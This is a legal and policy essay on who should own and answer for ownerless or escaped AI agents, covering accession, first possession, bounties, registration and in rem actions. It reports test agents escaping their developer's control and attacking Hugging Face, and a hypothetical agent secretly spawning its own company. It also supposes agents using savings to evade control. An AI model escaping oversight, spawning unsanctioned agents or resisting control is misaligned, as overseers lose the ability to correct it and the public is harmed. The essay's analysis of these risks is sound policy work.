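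The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

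The suit relies on California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which depends on who owns the models. A public nuisance is, roughly, an activity or condition that endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If the judge grants such an order, a court will have imposed a duty of control on a developer without any new statute on AI ownership. OpenAI may also find it hard to argue that the next incident was unforeseeable. Cameron notes that the company itself predicted in its announcement that such attacks would become more common.

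### Accession: Parent, Inc. and Orphan AI

If OpenAI had not come forward, the models would have looked ownerless to outsiders. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that ordinary property law can assign an owner to any such system. The person or company that originated the system owns it if it can be traced to them. Otherwise, it should normally belong to whoever first takes custody of it.

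Fagan is mainly concerned with useful systems that run without supervision. One example is a program that collects news stories, emails them to subscribers as a newsletter and takes their payments. If its ownership record were lost, the program would keep running, and it would be unclear who should pay tax on its profits. If no one paid the tax, the program could undercut competitors whose owners do.

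The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in a 2023 Bloomberg column that AI agents can create, or "spawn", further agents that no human asked for. According to Fagan, Cowen thinks nobody owns these spawned agents, because the original agent's owner never told it to create them. Cowen thinks leaving them untaxed would be a bad idea, since people could then renounce ownership of their AI systems and go on using them tax-free.

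Fagan would instead give a spawned agent to the owner of the agent that created it. The legal basis is *accession*, the rule that the owner of one thing acquires another closely connected with it. Under this rule, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and a landowner owns the soil that a river gradually deposits on the bank.

Fagan tests the idea on an imaginary company, Parent, Inc. Parent creates a program, Orphan AI, to search patent records for new inventions that would link existing ones, and tells it to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI creates a new tool and sets up a company called Orphan, Inc. Orphan, Inc. sells medical diagnostic software based on inventions Orphan AI found, and keeps the money.

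Current American law would probably prevent this. A corporation's directors must be human beings, and it is uncertain whether a limited liability company with no members can last beyond a 90-day grace period. Fagan assumes that the law changes and asks who would own Orphan, Inc. On Cowen's view, presumably nobody would. Fagan answers that Parent would, by comparison with the rule for mixed goods, which gives ownership of the result to the person who supplied the more valuable input. Orphan AI did most of the later work, but it could not have done any of it if Parent had not created it.

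The comparison does not settle the matter. Fagan quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought that one part of a compound object might count for more because it is more separate and independent, which would favour Orphan. Fagan therefore relies on the economic argument that Parent will invest less in Orphan AI if it cannot keep what Orphan AI produces.

That argument is about profits, but Parent would rather not own a spawned company that did harm. Fagan answers that courts could hold Parent strictly liable for Orphan AI's acts even if Parent could not have foreseen or prevented them. This approach is attractive because it stops Parent from claiming a spawned agent's profits while disowning the damage. But ownership would not give Parent control over a company it had never heard of. Parent could exercise control only earlier, by limiting what Orphan AI may create or by keeping a record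 of what it creates.

### First possession of untraceable systems

A system can become untraceable in several ways. Its owner might lose it, which Fagan compares to losing a pet without a tag. An AI system might create another that carries no information about its origin. Or somebody might hide their connection to a system to avoid tax or liability, and have it pay its own bills from an anonymous cryptocurrency account.

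Fagan applies the rule of *first possession* to these systems, under which a hunter who captures a wild elk owns it. Nobody can seize software that way, so Fagan suggests that the first person to gain decrypted access to the code should own the system. Such access is easy to verify, and the new owner can sell the system to someone who will make better use of it. American law would have to change first, because it prohibits the hacking that gaining access might involve.

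For Fagan, who owns the system also depends on where it is running. If it runs on a private server that only one firm can use, he would give it to that firm, because it probably came from there. If it runs on a cloud service such as Amazon's, Amazon would not automatically own it, because Amazon did nothing to attract the system and has no special reason to improve it.

Fagan argues that letting finders keep AI systems lost by accident would not lead creators to build fewer of them. Suppose a system costs 91 to build and is worth 100 to its creator. A creator who expects a 10 per cent chance of losing it values it at only 90 and does not build it, while one who ignores that possibility builds it. Fagan treats the second creator as typical, because people do not plan their accidents.

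Since July 2026 that assumption has been harder to defend for companies that test powerful agents, because they now know agents can escape. Under the rule, a company that takes this risk into account would spend more on containing a system it did not want to lose, which would be useful. But if the system was worth little and the finder took over its liabilities, the company might be glad to lose it.

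The rule also needs a waiting period, because a system that nobody can trace today may be traceable next week. Fagan compares such a system to an escaped wild animal and thinks its owner would probably lose it if tracing took long. English law gives the owner of a stray horse 96 hours to claim it. If the same period had run from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, it would have ended on 20 July, a day before OpenAI identified itself. Hugging Face would by then have owned any working copy of the unreleased model it had captured.

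### Why anyone would claim a dangerous system

Hunters compete for an elk because they want it. A finder has a reason to claim an AI system if

*v* + *b* > *c* + *d*,

where *v* is what the system is worth to the finder, *b* is any reward for capturing it, *c* is the cost of the capture, and *d* is the damages and taxes that come with owning it.

Suppose a lost program that prepares tax returns is worth $50,000, costs $10,000 to capture and brings $5,000 in liabilities. Somebody will claim it without a reward. A hacking agent that costs the same to capture is worth nothing to an honest finder. If the finder may delete it at once and owes nothing for the damage it has already done, a reward slightly above $10,000 is enough. But if the finder must also pay for $1 million of earlier damage, the reward has to exceed $1,010,000, and the public would in effect be paying the originator's debts.

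Fagan recognises that some systems are not worth claiming. If such a system is harmful, Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty to the first person who eliminates it or takes custody of it. A government agency could also compete, and if it succeeded first, nobody would collect the bounty. Fagan sees no advantage in automatically making the government the owner of every ownerless system, because ownership would not give it actual control and would remove the competition that might make it act quickly.

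Fagan wants the new owner to bear the system's liabilities but does not say whether these include liability for harm done before the capture. The new owner should not be liable for that earlier harm. English animal law does not make a passer-by responsible for a lost animal merely for catching it to prevent damage. Salvage law similarly rewards people who rescue a ship but does not make them its owners. A bounty could work the same way, leaving liability for earlier harm with the originator, if the originator is ever identified.

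Bounties would also create problems. A dishonest person could release a harmful agent and then collect the reward for capturing it. An honest finder who deleted an agent might destroy the only evidence of who had released it. Paying only for a preserved copy with its logs would reduce both problems, because investigators could use the copy and logs to look for the originator and recover the cost from them. Agents that copy themselves would be harder to deal with, because a finder who captures one copy may leave a hundred others running. The government would have to decide whether to pay for each copy or only for the last.

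Fagan's rule for private servers could also harm victims. It would give control of a malicious system, including ownership, to the owner of the server that hosts it, since the owner can switch the server off. If an agent installed itself on a hospital's server and attacked other companies from there, the hospital would become the agent's owner. Fagan suggests that insurance could cover the costs. A simpler rule would give the hospital the right to remove the agent without making the hospital liable for the attacks.

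### Openly released weights

Fagan's distinction between traceable and untraceable systems is hard to apply to open-weight models. Suppose an anonymous person downloads one, uses it to start an agent on a rented server and then abandons the agent. Investigators could trace the agent's model to its developer, but not the agent to the person who started it.

If tracing the model were enough to establish ownership, the developer would own the agent by accession. The comparison with mixed goods gives the same result, since training the model cost far more than writing the agent's instructions. The developer would then own every agent that anyone built on its model, including the profitable ones, even though it had released the model under a licence that lets people use it freely. It would also be liable for agents it could not find or stop.

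Few companies would publish weights on those terms, which would also weaken security. When Hugging Face began investigating the July attack, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company completed the analysis with an open-weight model on its own servers.

If the agent instead counted as untraceable, whoever captured it would own it. The model itself would be a copy of one that was already freely available, so the valuable part might be the agent's money and data, which could include money it had taken from other people. A first-possession rule would therefore have to let victims reclaim their property from the captor.

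The most sensible person to treat as the originator of an agent built on an open-weight model is whoever put it to work. The model's developer could still be responsible for its own conduct, such as publishing a model it knew to be dangerous. But if nobody can find the person who started the agent, there is no one to hold responsible as the originator.

### Registration and identifiers

Lawmakers could try to stop systems from becoming untraceable. Leibo and colleagues argue that anything society holds responsible must be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. A company has a registered name and an office, and an AI agent could have an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identifier (a digital code that others can check and that is hard to forge).

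Registration would work best for abandoned agents. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It would still need a hosting company. A law could require the host to record the name of a person responsible for the agent and to ask that person once a year to confirm that they still are. If nobody replied, the host would suspend the agent, ideally before it had done any harm. Registering every small program would be a burden, so a legislature might limit the requirement to agents that can spend money or act on other people's systems. An agent could still move to a host in a country without such a law.

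Identifiers carried by the agents themselves would do less against break-ins. An agent breaking in has no reason to show its identifier, and one using a stranger's account appears to be that stranger. Car thieves can remove number plates too, but the police can stop a car that has none. Websites could similarly turn away agents without identifiers, which would encourage honest owners to register. In the booking case an identifier would have added little, because the agent was presumably using its user's account with the gym.

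Hugging Face needed someone to search the developers' records. A law could require large developers to check, within a day or two of a victim reporting an attack with supporting evidence, whether one of their models was involved. That might have shortened the wait in July, if OpenAI's records were good enough. It would not have helped if the attacker had been running an open-weight model on a private computer, because no developer would have had records to search.

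### Actions against ships

If registration fails and nobody responsible can be found, Leibo and colleagues suggest taking legal action against the AI system itself, an approach modeled on maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage far from home, while its owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies. Maritime law therefore allows an action *in rem*, meaning against a thing. A court can have the ship arrested and, if the owners do not appear and satisfy the claim, order the sale of the ship or its cargo to pay the victim.

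Maritime law can hold a ship itself liable without anyone believing that ships are conscious. Leibo and colleagues propose giving ownerless AI agents a limited form of legal personhood on the same practical basis. An agent could be subject to sanctions without having a right to vote, for example. After a judgment against it, a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software.

AI systems lack some features that make ships suitable for this treatment. A ship is in one place at a time and is usually valuable, and arresting it puts pressure on the owner, who has to come to court to get it back. If the owner of an AI agent had kept another copy, they could ignore the arrest and start again with that copy. An agent built on a free model may also have no resale value, in which case a victim could collect only the money the agent held, much as the Roman *peculium* limited what some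 creditors could claim.

The proposal is more convincing for an agent that supports itself, because a court could seize its funds, which would also stop it from paying for its server. But the court would first have to find the funds and the server. Arrest is therefore useful for systems that can be located but have no owner, such as the self-funding agent whose owner has died, and much less useful against systems that somebody has deliberately hidden.

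A court could order such an arrest without calling the agent a person. German authorities can revoke a driverless vehicle's operating permit whatever the vehicle's legal status, and a legislature could let judges freeze an ownerless agent's account and order its host to shut it down. Personhood would let a victim get a judgment against the agent itself, but that would help only if there were money to collect.

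### Property, deterrence and personhood

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and bring claims in court. They are concerned with systems that have their own goals, which people might try to change or might frustrate by switching the systems off. They argue that a system that owned nothing would have little to lose by resisting. If it could trade and keep what it earned, it would benefit from peaceful relations with people, and courts could deter it by threatening to take its property.

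This would deter only a system that valued its property or what the property could buy. The models that attacked Hugging Face probably valued neither. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving their test, and the threat of a fine would have mattered to them only if it had affected the test. Salib and Goldstein's argument is better suited to future systems with long-term plans. But property would give those systems power as well as something to lose. An agent with savings could rent more servers or hire people to help it avoid control.

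In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant object to AI personhood because people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, and victims might have no effective way to hold the artificial persons to account. A company could assign its riskiest work to an AI system with its own legal identity and very little money. If the system caused harm, the victim would win a judgment against it but collect nothing from the company. Idaho, Utah and several other states have ruled out AI personhood.

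Fagan adds that personhood would not solve the problem of tracing. An AI system that could own property might create hidden agents, have them do risky work while appearing independent, and secretly collect their earnings. Investigators would then have to find a hidden owner, just as they would if the owner were human. Fagan proposes assigning the hidden agents to a traceable owner who can pay taxes and damages.

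The limited personhood that Leibo and colleagues describe is less open to Bryson and colleagues' objection, because it is meant especially for systems with no identifiable owner. But this limit would reward owners for making themselves unidentifiable. An owner who hid well enough could lose only the agent's own funds, whereas an honest owner might have to pay the full damages. To avoid this, a judgment against the agent would have to leave the victim free to sue any owner found later, so that the agent's funds add to the owner's liability instead of replacing it.

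### Duties owed to the thing itself

Another objection to the ownership approach is that an owner's duties protect other people from the property but don't protect the property itself. If some AI systems turned out to have interests, treating them as property would ignore those interests. Leibo and colleagues describe guardianship as an alternative. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a community might one day feel a similar duty towards an AI system that had taught its children and preserved its history for generations.

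The law can protect the interests of something that is owned. Animals are property in England, yet the Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires the person responsible for an animal to take reasonable steps to meet its needs, and an owner always counts as responsible. A legislature could similarly protect an AI system's interests, if it had any, while still allowing people to own it.

Guardianship would affect decisions about control more. An owner may generally switch off an AI system for any reason, whereas a guardian would have to consider what was good for the system. If the system became dangerous, the guardian's duty to preserve it could conflict with the public's interest in stopping it. A legislature that appointed guardians for AI systems would therefore need to give someone else the power to shut the systems down.
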